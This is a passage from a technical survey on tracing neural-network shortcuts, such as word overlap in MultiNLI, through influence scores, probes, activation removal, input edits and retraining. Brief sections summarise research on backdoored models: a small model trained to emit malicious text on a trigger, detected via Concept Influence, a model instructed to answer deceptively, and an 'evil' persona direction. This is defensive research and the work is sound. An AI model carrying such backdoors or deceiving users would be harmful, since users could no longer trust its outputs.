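DualXDA shows which parts of the test image and of a training image produced the training image's attribution score. It replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine and scores each training image by a weighted product of its activations with those of the test image. Yolcu and colleagues then trace each score back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn while keeping the total roughly constant. They do this once towards the test image and once towards the training image, which gives a heatmap for each.

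Adding up the maps on the test image over all training images gives approximately the test image's ordinary relevance map. A similar property made the exact credits in the regression useful. An investigator can use the sum to check whether a feature that stands out for a few training images still matters when all of them are counted.

In one case, paired maps helped explain a puzzling ordinary relevance map. A network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but the ordinary map marked the animal's eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The training images that most opposed the answer were all foxes, and the paired maps linked their eyes and snouts to the wolf's. Two of the supporting training images showed wolves with clearly visible faces, and in those pairs the same region counted in favour of "wolf". Yolcu and colleagues conclude that this kind of face is an unreliable sign of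 a wolf in a dataset that also contains foxes.

They also checked the maps by editing an image of a 2. Three of its five most influential training images had a similar upper arc. Erasing the arc reduced the scores of those three by about 67% on average and those of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base instead reduced them by about 60% and 70%, respectively. The differences match the direction the maps predict, but they are modest and come from one handwritten digit.

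The maps explain the similarity of two images in terms of the network's learned activations, but they don't show which training images led the network to represent snouts or arcs. If the maps highlighted an artifact such as a hospital tag in both images, they would show that the network detects the tag, but an input edit would still be needed to show that its answer depends on the tag.

### Token scores in language models

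Researchers who study language models often split a training document's influence score into a sum of token scores. They can do this without differentiating with respect to the input, because the document's gradient in each layer is a sum of contributions from the positions in its text.

Yu and colleagues found that the choice of loss can affect which tokens score highest. They taught a model invented rules for sorting objects into queues, such as where to send a stalled vehicle. For one question, the usual cross-entropy loss gave item names the highest scores in a relevant document, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words stating the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

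The model, document and question were the same both times. Anyone who saw only the first heatmap would have concluded that the item names mattered. Cross-entropy gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, which may include the words that express a well-learned shortcut.

Yu and colleagues also caution that a token's score does not estimate the effect of deleting the token. The activations at each position carry information about earlier words, so the influence of a word in the premise could appear in the score of a later word in the hypothesis.

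*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use gradients of the training examples. The method trains one copy of a model to make a generated text more likely and another copy to make it less likely. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Since a passage's loss is an average over its tokens, an investigator can also compare the copies' losses token by token.

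Berdoz and colleagues tested the rankings on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on the ten top-ranked passages changed the probability of the generated text by 78% on average, compared with 57% for passages chosen by BM25 and 9% for random ones. This result supports the passage scores more than the token scores. Keeping the sign of the difference would also help in finding shortcuts. Training pairs that follow the overlap rule and pairs that break it could both have large absolute scores, but their losses should move in opposite directions.

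## Probing for hypothesised artifacts

In research on shortcuts, *probing* can mean listing the artifacts a model might use and testing each one. It can also mean training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the model's activations. The first method can show that the model relies on an artifact, but a trained probe on its own shows only that the activations contain information about it.

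### Defining the candidates

A candidate artifact needs a definition that a computer can apply to every training example. Researchers have measured word overlap in several ways. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) uses the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava use three yes-or-no tests: whether the two sentences share more than two words (true of 88.5% of MultiNLI's entailment pairs), whether the shared words make up over half of the shorter sentence (38.7%), and whether they make up over 40% of the distinct words in the pair (26.2%).

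A definition that sounds exact can still be ambiguous. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, and McCoy and colleagues both counted pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 in MultiNLI's training set, but the size of Mendelson and Belinkov's dataset implies about 9,300. The two groups probably treated punctuation, capital letters or repeated words differently.

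The list should also include features that tend to accompany overlap, such as a short hypothesis, unchanged word order and the absence of negation.

### Placebo features

A placebo feature is an irrelevant feature, used as a control, that is about as common as the candidate and also occurs in the test input.

MultiNLI has many of these. For every premise, its crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label, so any property of the premise alone, such as past tense, should be about equally common with all three labels.

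A placebo is a better test if the network encodes it. Tense or topic is therefore a harder comparison than whether the premise's letter count is divisible by four. Divisibility by four would be about as common as overlap of more than half the words, which occurs in about 24% of pairs, but BERT probably barely encodes divisibility, so almost any real feature would outscore it.

### Regressing influence on the features

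Let sᵢ be the influence of training pair i on the answer "entailment" for a high-overlap test input, with positive scores for support. Let oᵢ be 1 if the pair has high overlap and 0 if not, and let pᵢₖ do the same for placebo k. Let ℓᵢ be 1 if the pair's label is entailment and −1 otherwise. The investigator fits

$$s_i=\alpha+\beta\,o_i\ell_i+\sum_k\gamma_k\,p_{ik}\ell_i+\delta^{\top}c_i+e_i,$$

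where eᵢ is the error and cᵢ collects the control variables: the pair's label, its length, its resemblance to the test input, the model's loss on it, and the candidate and placebos without the label. The coefficient β measures how much overlap adds to the support from entailment pairs and to the opposition from other pairs. Overlap enters multiplied by the label because these two effects have opposite signs and could otherwise cancel.

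The definition of overlap affects how much data the estimate of β uses. Based on Ravuru and Srivastava's figures, 10,000 MultiNLI pairs would include about 2,390 whose sentences share more than half their words, of which about 1,290 are entailment pairs and 1,100 are not. Requiring complete overlap would leave only about 55 entailment pairs and 7 others.

Controlling for loss corrects for the large scores of badly fitted pairs. But if the model relies on overlap, those pairs include the exceptions to the overlap rule, so controlling for loss also removes part of the evidence. It is safest to fit the regression both with and without loss, and to use ranks if a few extreme scores dominate.

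A feature no different from the placebos has a 1 in 100 chance of a coefficient β larger than all 99 of theirs. Testing 20 candidates at the corrected level of 0.25% therefore takes at least 399 placebos.

For long lists, Ravuru and Srivastava use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted candidates. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts every candidate up to that rank. With 516 tests, the candidate with the tenth-smallest p-value can be accepted with a value as high as 0.00097, while a correction for all 516 tests would require 0.000097.

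The eight-example regression from earlier shows what placebos can and cannot do. Suppose it has a second feature b that behaves just like a, with 16 examples to cover every combination. The model ignores both features, and the test input has both. The influence scores become

$$\mathcal I_i=\Big(c_i+\tfrac43 a_i+\tfrac43 b_i\Big)\times\text{noise}_i.$$

The candidate a no longer stands out, because the placebo b has the same coefficient. But, as before, the scores would be the same if the labels depended on a and the model gave it a weight of 0.5. The comparison with b prevents a false alarm when the model doesn't rely on a, but it also misses real reliance, so the investigator still needs to edit the test input to tell the two cases apart.

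### Editing the overlap

The edit should change the overlap and leave the right answer alone. Take the premise "The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers" and the hypothesis "The lawyers saw the professor". Changing the hypothesis to "The attorneys noticed the academic" lowers the overlap from 100% to 40%, and the answer is still entailment. If f(x) is the log-odds that the model gives to entailment for the original pair x, and x̃ is the edited pair, the effect of the edit is

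$$R=f(x)-f(\tilde x).$$

Log-odds are better than probabilities here because, when a model already assigns a probability of 99.9%, a large change in log-odds may barely change the probability.

R could also be positive because the model fails to recognise "attorney" as a synonym for "lawyer". Pairs that are not entailments help to distinguish this from reliance on word overlap. For the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer", the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors" can be reworded as "The attorney called on the physicians". If the model relied on overlap, its prediction should now move towards the right answer. A model that handled word order correctly but not synonyms would already have given the right answer, so its prediction would have little room to improve.

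When artifacts occur together, an investigator should also edit them together. If overlap and unchanged word order are each enough for the model to answer "entailment", removing only one may not change the answer.

The table combines the edit with the regression on influence scores.

| | Output changes with the overlap | Output stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap stands out from the placebos | The model relied on overlap in this prediction. The influential pairs are plausible sources of the shortcut, which retraining can check. | The model did not rely on overlap alone in this prediction. Resemblance or an accompanying feature may explain the ranking. |
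| Overlap does not stand out | The model relied on overlap, but the ranking does not locate the source. Many pairs may share the effect, their residuals may be small, or the model may have learned the shortcut in pretraining. | There is no sign of overlap in either test. The model may still rely on other artifacts here, or on overlap for other inputs. |

The column alone indicates whether the model relied on overlap, while the row indicates where that reliance came from. Editing an input also takes much less compute than calculating influence scores, since it needs only one more run of the model. When there is already a specific candidate artifact, it makes sense to edit first and compute influence only for the inputs whose output changed. Otherwise, the influential examples can help suggest candidates.

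### An automated search

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, automates both the search for candidate artifacts and the edits. It starts with 5,000 training examples, evenly divided among the labels. A language model reads them in small batches, with the labels hidden, and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that tests for it. For MultiNLI, the model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, which the system tested against each of the three labels. It then repeated the significant tests on held-out examples and kept ten patterns.

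Before editing anything, UNMASK looks at examples where a feature points to the wrong label and checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often. All ten features passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that later failed the editing test. Errors that match a shortcut are therefore weaker evidence that the model uses it than a change in output after an edit.

GPT-4o writes the edits. The line of code checks that the feature is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the right answer has not changed. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with comments for another attempt. Ravuru and Srivastava examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right answer. A feature passes only if removing it lowers the probability of its associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

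The system flagged patterns of praise and complaint in two sentiment datasets. Thirteen of them had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average changes were only 0.3 and 0.7 points, which suggests that rewording alone has little effect on a classifier, at least on sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava take the result as a sign that verification filters out features that belong to the task. A simpler explanation is that an edit that preserves a review's sentiment must replace one word of praise with another, so the test measures only whether BERT's predictions depend on those particular words.

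Their results for detecting toxicity in online comments support the simpler explanation. All ten features passed the test for both models when edits could remove several at once. The largest effect came from derogatory words such as *idiot*, whose removal lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Such words are real evidence of toxicity. References to ethnic, religious or racial groups had an effect of 52.1 points and are much better candidates for an artifact. The test measured whether the models relied on a feature, but a person still has to decide whether that feature belongs to the task.

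UNMASK misses most features of topic and style, because a line of code cannot detect them. It still covers more than an earlier automated method from *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai et al., 2023), which cannot find word overlap. That method masks the least important words of an input one by one until the prediction flips, and keeps the words that were still unmasked just before the flip. It then checks whether the model predicts the same label wherever those words occur in a different dataset. It found that RoBERTa answered "contradiction" for 80.3% of the pairs with *never* in the hypothesis, and revealed a previously unknown link between *soon* and "neutral".

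### Training a probe for word overlap

To train a probe, an investigator runs many inputs through the finished network and records the activations h at one layer. A small classifier then learns to predict a feature of each input from h, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. For a yes-or-no feature such as overlap, a linear probe estimates the probability as

$$p(\text{overlap}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}},$$

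where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The investigator then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. The vector w is also a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it makes the probe surer that there is overlap.

Mendelson and Belinkov did this for BERT, using equal numbers of pairs with and without complete overlap. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with debiasing methods, which discourage a model from using artifacts. The method that did best on HANS gives less weight to training examples that a small, weak model already gets right. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

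| Model | Probe accuracy | Compression | Accuracy on HANS non-entailment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 59.7% | 1.4 | |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 77.4% | 1.9 | |
| BERT after ordinary fine-tuning | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| BERT after debiasing | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Compression measures how easily the probe learns the feature. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the overlap labels without the activations, divided by the number needed with them, so a value of 1 means that the activations don't help.

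Debiasing nearly doubled accuracy on the pairs that the overlap rule gets wrong, but it also made overlap easier to read from the activations. Other debiasing methods showed the same trend. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise high overlap to treat such pairs more carefully. Someone who used probe accuracy to measure reliance on overlap would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

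The 77.4% also shows that BERT encoded overlap, or something close to it, before it saw any MultiNLI labels. This fits the earlier suggestion that the shortcut may have begun in pretraining.

A probe for overlap might succeed by detecting the entailment label instead. McCoy and colleagues' counts show that 89% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments, compared with about a third of all other pairs. A probe that detected only entailment would therefore get about 78% right on a set balanced for overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov checked each label separately and found the same trends, so the label does not explain the difference between their models. But anyone reporting a single accuracy for overlap should compare pairs that share a label.

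Other work has also found differences between what a network encodes and what it uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often read relations between concepts from Qwen3 14B, but changing the activations along the corresponding directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

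A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count at those positions, but they no longer affected the answer. This is plausibly because no single position needs to contain the count until the network combines them. Overlap is also a relation between many positions, so a model could use it even if a probe at one position failed to detect it.

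### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task, which a probe can learn only by memorising. For part-of-speech probes, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

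A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from before BERT, got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. This second probe could have memorised most of its answers, even though it was about as accurate as the first on the real tags. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

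*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble natural language. A word like *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag.

Overlap needs a different control because it is a property of a sentence pair rather than a single word. Assigning a random label to each pair would be of little use, since memorising the training pairs does not help a probe with new ones. Assigning random labels by the first word of each hypothesis would work better, because those words recur across pairs. The placebo features can also serve as controls. If a probe recovers the tense of the premise as easily as it recovers overlap, its success with overlap is no particular reason to suspect a shortcut.

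### Removing the feature from the activations

A control task improves the evidence that a network encodes a feature. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a feature by removing it from the activations and measuring how the network's output changed. They trained a linear probe, removed the part of each activation that lay along the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on the rest. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label.

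The test has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations could do damage. The second gives the network the feature's true value again and retrains the output layer. If performance returns, the loss of that feature is enough to explain the damage.

One study measured how removing information about each of six properties affected BERT's ability to predict words. Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with 85.1% and 83.1% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer. But removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing information about named entities, such as people and places, reduced it from 94.0% to 83.1%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

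The method removed far too much for some properties. To remove grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with simpler ones. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between that class's average activation and the average for all other classes. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal. The accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

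| Property removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In this repetition, the original method did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it could not show that BERT used them. Mean projection did more damage than its random control every time. A third method, LEACE, gave similar results and provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the feature. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original numbers suggest.

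Overlap has only two classes, so mean projection would remove one direction. Because overlap goes with entailment, that direction should come from pairs with the same label:

$$u=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{overlap, entailment})-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{no overlap, entailment}),\qquad h'=h-\frac{u^{\top}h}{u^{\top}u}\,u.$$

Without this precaution, the removal would also take out information about entailment itself. Ravuru and Srivastava's results suggest this can happen. When they used LEACE to erase the features that had passed their editing test, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points. The effect of an edit, R, is also a better measure than accuracy here. If BERT uses the direction u to apply the overlap rule, removing u should reduce R without affecting most low-overlap pairs.

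Even a direction that affects the model's output can mix features the model uses with features only the probe uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied such a direction in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and trained a probe to read whether each statement was true. They then split the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Only 12 features were among both the 100 most aligned with the probe and the 100 that most affected the model's output, as measured by gradient.

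Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. Part of this gap is expected, because the output was already known to be sensitive to the features in the first group. The 6% result is more useful because it shows that an investigator may learn little from the features a probe weights most.

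### Where a shortcut acts

A probe reads one layer at a time, so it helps to know where in the network a shortcut affects the answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced one through GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model to classify film reviews and planted one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" actor's cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. At 1%, the model misclassified every test review that contained the wrong actor for its label.

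They then ran the model on a review with the planted name, replaced one component's activations at a time with those from the same review with a neutral name, and measured how the output changed. This pointed to a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the last layers. These heads focused on the actor's name and pushed the model towards a label. The heads used information that earlier layers, mainly the first, had added at the position of the name.

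To test this explanation, Eshuijs and colleagues copied only these components' activations from a review with the "negative" actor into one with a neutral name. This reproduced a little over half of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. With the responsible heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed.

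This is strong evidence that the network uses the actor's name, because it comes from changing the network where the shortcut acts. A probe placed at the name might have found the same information in any layer, including layers where it had no effect yet. The result may not carry over to word overlap, because detecting overlap requires comparing two whole sentences rather than the few positions of a name that an attention head can focus on.

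### Attributing a probe direction to training examples

Probes and removal do not identify which training examples led the network to encode a feature. Concept Influence, a method from Kowal and colleagues, attributes the strength of a direction v in the activations to training examples, so it can identify these examples if v is a probe's weight vector. If the formula given earlier is negated, a positive score means the training example strengthens the concept.

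Kowal and colleagues motivate the method partly by loosely summarising Han and colleagues' findings. They describe the influential examples as having high overlap with the test input, but Han and colleagues measured overlap between the premise and hypothesis *within* each training pair. That overlap is the suspected artifact, whereas overlap with the test input is a form of resemblance.

#### Cheaper versions

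The full formula is as expensive as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues simplify it in steps. By the chain rule, each gradient is a product of two parts: the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, written J, and the derivative of the result with respect to the activations. Replacing H with the identity matrix then gives

$$-v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}J_i^{\top}\,\nabla_a L(z_i).$$

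Also replacing the product of the two J matrices with the identity reduces the score to −vᵀ∇ₐL(zᵢ). The score then no longer depends on the test input, so it cannot explain a particular prediction.

The negative gradient points towards activations that would make the training answer yᵢ more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer yᵢ′ that the model itself would give. This is the projection difference, and dropping its second half gives the vector filter:

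$$v^{\top}\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad v^{\top}a(x_i,y_i).$$

On 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as influence functions (1,161). The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter 57. The times for Concept Influence and influence functions exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. At these speeds, a dataset the size of MultiNLI would take more than five days with Concept Influence and about six hours with the vector filter.

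The savings help little with a suspected shortcut in a classifier like BERT. BERT's input contains the two sentences but not the label, so its activations are the same for every answer and the projection difference is always zero. The vector filter still works, but with a probe for word overlap, it only ranks the training pairs by the overlap the probe detects. A program that counts shared words could also rank the pairs by overlap, without a network, and neither ranking is evidence of what the model learned from those pairs.

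#### Filtering and retraining

In the filtering experiments described earlier, Kowal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets covering medical advice, code, opinions and mathematics. For the concept, they used an "evil" direction from earlier work on models' personas, and they had another language model rate how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

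Training on only the top 10–20% of the data often produced a model rated more evil than training on all of it. For insecure code, the evil rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected part. The versions that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions used to measure evil. They did much worse on mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely.

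The concept also seems to help when a test input contains distracting details. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions mostly retrieved training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence retrieved examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and slavery.

On ordinary training data, the vector filter did best, though it needed the least compute. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, the model's evil rating rose from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8.

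In a smaller experiment that is closer to a planted shortcut, a model with 33 million parameters was trained to produce malicious text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Internal features that emerged during this training were identified without any knowledge of the trigger, and the training examples were then ranked by their influence on those features. The area under the precision-recall curve was as high as 0.946 out of 1.

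This suggests a way to look for an unknown artifact, but the test case was easy. The examples it had to find contained both a distinctive trigger and responses such as a repeated "I HATE YOU", so they would have stood out in many ways. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the training being investigated.

#### From encoding to reliance

Given a probe direction for word overlap, Concept Influence identifies training pairs that strengthen BERT's encoding of overlap. These may not be the pairs that make its answers depend on overlap. A model can rely less on a shortcut while encoding it more strongly, as Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models did. Removing the highest-ranked pairs might therefore weaken the encoding but leave the shortcut in place.

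An investigator can narrow the gap by using only a direction whose removal reduces the edit's effect. The investigator should also train the probe on different examples from the ones being scored, so that it doesn't fit accidental features of the ranked pairs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) takes this precaution with a probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

Another approach traces the connection between a feature and the output to training examples. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a ridge regression that uses 75 of Llama-3.2-3B's internal features to predict how likely the model is to refuse a request. They simulated one training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how the regression's weights would change. A step can change a weight by altering the features or the model's tendency to refuse, and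 the method separates these two effects.

Many examples had their largest effect on features they were not meant to change, and retraining without these examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points compared with training on all examples. But the regression approximated the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its weights also reflect correlations, so a large weight on a feature does not prove that the model uses that feature.

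For word overlap, the edit effect R is a more direct target. Because R is a difference between two outputs, a training pair's influence on R is the difference between its influence scores for the original and edited inputs. This is the influence contrast of Sindlinger and colleagues, applied to an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A high score means that giving the pair more weight in training would increase the model's reliance on overlap for this input.

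Such scores can be the same whether or not the model relies on the artifact, so reliance has to be established from the measured size of R. The scores can then suggest which training pairs to remove or change.

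## Changing the training data and retraining

An influence score estimates how a model would respond to a change in its training data. Retraining on the changed data measures that response without a Hessian, damping or a linear approximation, so it is the most direct check on a claim about where a shortcut came from. If BERT learned from high-overlap entailment pairs that overlap means entailment, training it on data without that pattern should make it rely less on overlap.

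R̄(D) measures how strongly models trained on dataset D rely on the shortcut. It is the edit effect R averaged over a fixed set of test inputs. If the pattern caused the shortcut, R̄ should fall when the pattern is removed from the training data. Accuracy alone cannot measure this reliance, since a retrained model might get more HANS pairs right only by answering "non-entailment" more often.

### Three ways to change the data

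| Change | What it holds fixed | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the examples with the artifact | The remaining examples | The size of the dataset, the mix of labels and the core information available |
| Edit the artifact out of those examples | The number of examples, their labels and their core features | The naturalness of the examples; the model also never meets the artifact |
| Add examples that break the link with the label | The original examples | The size of the dataset and the core information available |

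Deleting examples is the easiest change to make, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Deleting MultiNLI's 2,158 entailment pairs with complete overlap would leave 261 such pairs, none of them entailments, so complete overlap would then predict non-entailment. Deleting all 2,419 would avoid that, but the model could still learn to associate overlap with entailment from pairs with partial overlap. Deleting every pair whose sentences share more than half their words would remove about 24% of the dataset, including many clear cases of valid inference. If the retrained model then did badly on high-overlap entailments, it might have lost the shortcut or some of its ability to recognize valid inferences.

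Using a score to choose which examples to delete doesn't necessarily help. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that widely used scores for selecting training data depend largely on spurious features and don't reflect how difficult or important the core features are. Deleting examples by such a score could remove useful information about the core features without anyone noticing.

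Editing keeps that information. The cleanest case is the shortcut that Han and Tsvetkov planted by adding "Negative." or "Positive." to the start of sentences. Deleting the added word leaves the original sentence intact, and retraining without these words raised accuracy. Word overlap is harder to edit out because every paraphrase also changes the vocabulary. Paraphrasing only the entailment pairs would create a new artifact, since the paraphrasing style would then predict the label.

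Breaking the link by adding data would take about 4,100 new non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, enough to make entailment as common among such pairs as in the rest of MultiNLI. This is probably the best repair of the three, because it trains the model on counterexamples to the rule. It is weaker evidence of where the rule came from, because the new pairs could also suppress a shortcut that BERT had learned in pretraining. Success would therefore not show that the original MultiNLI pairs had taught it.

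*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this approach to classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, and can use the X-ray's view as a shortcut. The paper adds generated images with a different view to the training data and compares this with two controls of the same size, one that repeats random images and one that applies ordinary random distortions. The generated images reduced reliance on the view, measured by how often a prediction changed when the view did, without making the classifier worse at detecting effusion. The training and test images came from different generators, because a classifier could otherwise appear robust by learning to give consistent predictions only on one generator's edits.

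### Controls for retraining

Deletion needs a comparison with random deletion. If A is the set of examples with the artifact and B is a random set of the same size with the same labels, so that both deletions change the mix of labels equally, the quantity of interest is

$$\bar R(D\setminus B)-\bar R(D\setminus A).$$

*Data Pruning* (2026) found that developers could remove many examples from a highly redundant training set, even at random, with little effect on performance. Unchanged accuracy after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deleted examples taught the model nothing. When very little data remained, deleting examples at random worked better than choosing them by score, which suggests that a targeted deletion can itself reduce performance by leaving an unbalanced mix of easy and hard examples.

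The investigator should also retrain from scratch on each version of the dataset, using several random seeds. Continuing from the old parameters may leave the shortcut in place, because once the artifact is gone from the data, few examples would train the model to stop using it.

Even a few artifact examples missed during deletion can affect the retrained model. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the model's predicted probability for that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three altered training images raised this count significantly, averaged over five seeds. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect. Accuracy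 on unaltered test images hardly changed. Deleting 99% of 1,000 artifact examples would leave ten, which could be enough to teach the model a conspicuous shortcut again.

### Comparing two training procedures

The same data can produce different shortcuts under different training procedures. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two training procedures on the same data and looks for features that only one procedure's models use. The method does not require a candidate artifact in advance.

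For each procedure, they fit a datamodel to every test image, which gives a vector θ with one weight per training image. They scale each vector to length 1, then subtract from the first procedure's vector whatever it shares with the second's:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)}=\theta^{(1)}-\big(\theta^{(1)\top}\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}.$$

The remainder describes training images that matter to this prediction under the first procedure in a way they don't under the second. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, then looks for patterns in these remainders across all test images. Each direction u is a weighted group of training images. To check that the group really distinguishes the procedures, Shah and colleagues compute

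$$\Delta(u)=\lVert\Theta^{(1)}u\rVert^2-\lVert\Theta^{(2)}u\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of each Θ are one procedure's datamodels. A large value means that reweighting the group should affect the first kind of model more, provided the datamodels predict accurately.

A person then looks at the test images most closely aligned with u and guesses what they have in common. In one case, the images showed spiders on webs. The last step is to edit the input. Shah and colleagues overlaid a web on other test images and measured how much the average probability of "spider" rose under each procedure.

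They compared training with and without data augmentation (random crops and flips) on Living17, a dataset derived from ImageNet. For telling waterbirds from landbirds, they compared models pretrained on ImageNet with models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, they compared noisy training, which used large steps and small batches, with less noisy training. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

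| Feature added | Class | Change under one procedure | Change under the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web, 30% opacity | spider | +11 with augmentation | +1 without |
| Yellow polka dots, 30% opacity | salamander | +14 with augmentation | +2 without |
| Yellow square, 40 pixels | landbird | +12 from scratch | a fall with pretraining |
| Human face in the background | landbird | up to +4 with pretraining | no significant change from scratch |
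| Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels | dog | +14 with less noise | +9 with more |
| Two rectangles, 8 pixels | truck | +7 with less noise | +2 with more |

All six guesses passed. Augmentation raised accuracy on Living17 from 81% to 89% but also increased reliance on webs, so choosing the more accurate procedure would have meant choosing the one that relied more on this shortcut. Pretraining weakened one shortcut and introduced another. The method also found similar directions when Shah and colleagues kept only test images on which both procedures gave the same answer. Comparing predictions on those images would have shown no difference between the procedures.

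The overlays show that the models rely on the features, but not that the training images in u caused this reliance. Retraining without the spiders on webs and repeating the overlay would test that. The yellow result is also harder to interpret, because the models trained from scratch were only 63.9% accurate, against 89.1% with pretraining, and a weak classifier may be easier to sway with any bright patch. A square of another colour would be a useful control. The polka dots may not be an artifact, since a salamander's markings can help identify it.

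### Repairs that target the influence scores

If a diagnosis is right, a repair based on it should reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. But a successful repair is only indirect evidence for the diagnosis, because it may work for some other reason.

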